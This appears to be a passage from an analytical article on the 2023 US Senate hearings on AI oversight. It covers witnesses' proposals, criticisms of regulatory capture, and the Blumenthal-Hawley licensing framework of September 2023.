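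Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, applauded the choice of witnesses but wanted more than they had asked for. He wanted the government to have the power to pause development of AI more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, and owners of large computing facilities to have to register them. Bengio and Russell had signed the institute's open letter in March asking for a six-month pause, as the Press Herald noted in its reprint of the Post's story, but neither asked for a pause during the hearing. Aguirre also claimed that the world's leading experts agreed on a pause, but LeCun, at least, did not.

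The Post's report included sceptics who rejected the short timelines and pointed out that exaggerating AI's power could help companies sell it. This is a fair reason to check Amodei's claims, but it applies poorly to the two professors. Amodei also said things that were unlikely to help sell AI, telling the senators that his safety methods were imperfect and that chatbots were not yet particularly effective at acting on the internet.

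The best-known criticisms of large developers' influence were made on other occasions. After Altman's testimony in May, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on without real liability. Blumenthal and Hawley had a partial answer, since they also wanted citizens to be able to sue. LeCun made a broader criticism in an October 2023 post, which was copied into the forum discussion *Regulate Us!*. He accused Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of trying to capture regulation of the industry, and said that scientists such as Bengio were giving them ammunition. Like Hawley, he feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

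Amodei's testimony supports this accusation only in part. He did not ask for a licence or a new agency, and he wanted public money for independent research on testing. He also said he might not object to the open models released so far. But compulsory tests cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and his warning about larger open models concerned products that competed with his company's. His proposals could be good policy and still benefit his company.

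The criticism that talk of extinction crowds out present harms applies more to the headlines than to the hearing. Ten of the 20 lines of questioning were about deception, data, creative work, corporate power or labour. Still, nobody asked about racial discrimination in lending or policing, although Bengio had raised biased loans and facial recognition in his written statement. The panel also had no specialist in such harms who might have drawn the senators' attention to them.

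### The September framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page framework for an AI law. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, with testing before release, audits and incident reports. It also included a right to sue, export controls, notices telling people when they are dealing with AI, and safety brakes for high-risk uses. The framework adopted much of what Amodei had wanted on testing and chips, Bengio's licences, and parts of Russell's rules on disclosure and shutdown. It left out Russell's automatic recall and Bengio's international laboratories, and it didn't commit the government to matching the industry's spending with money for safety. The framework never became law. At a hearing in September 2024, covered in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of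 AI*, Blumenthal was still inviting suggestions, and said he feared Congress would do "too little too late", as it had with social media.
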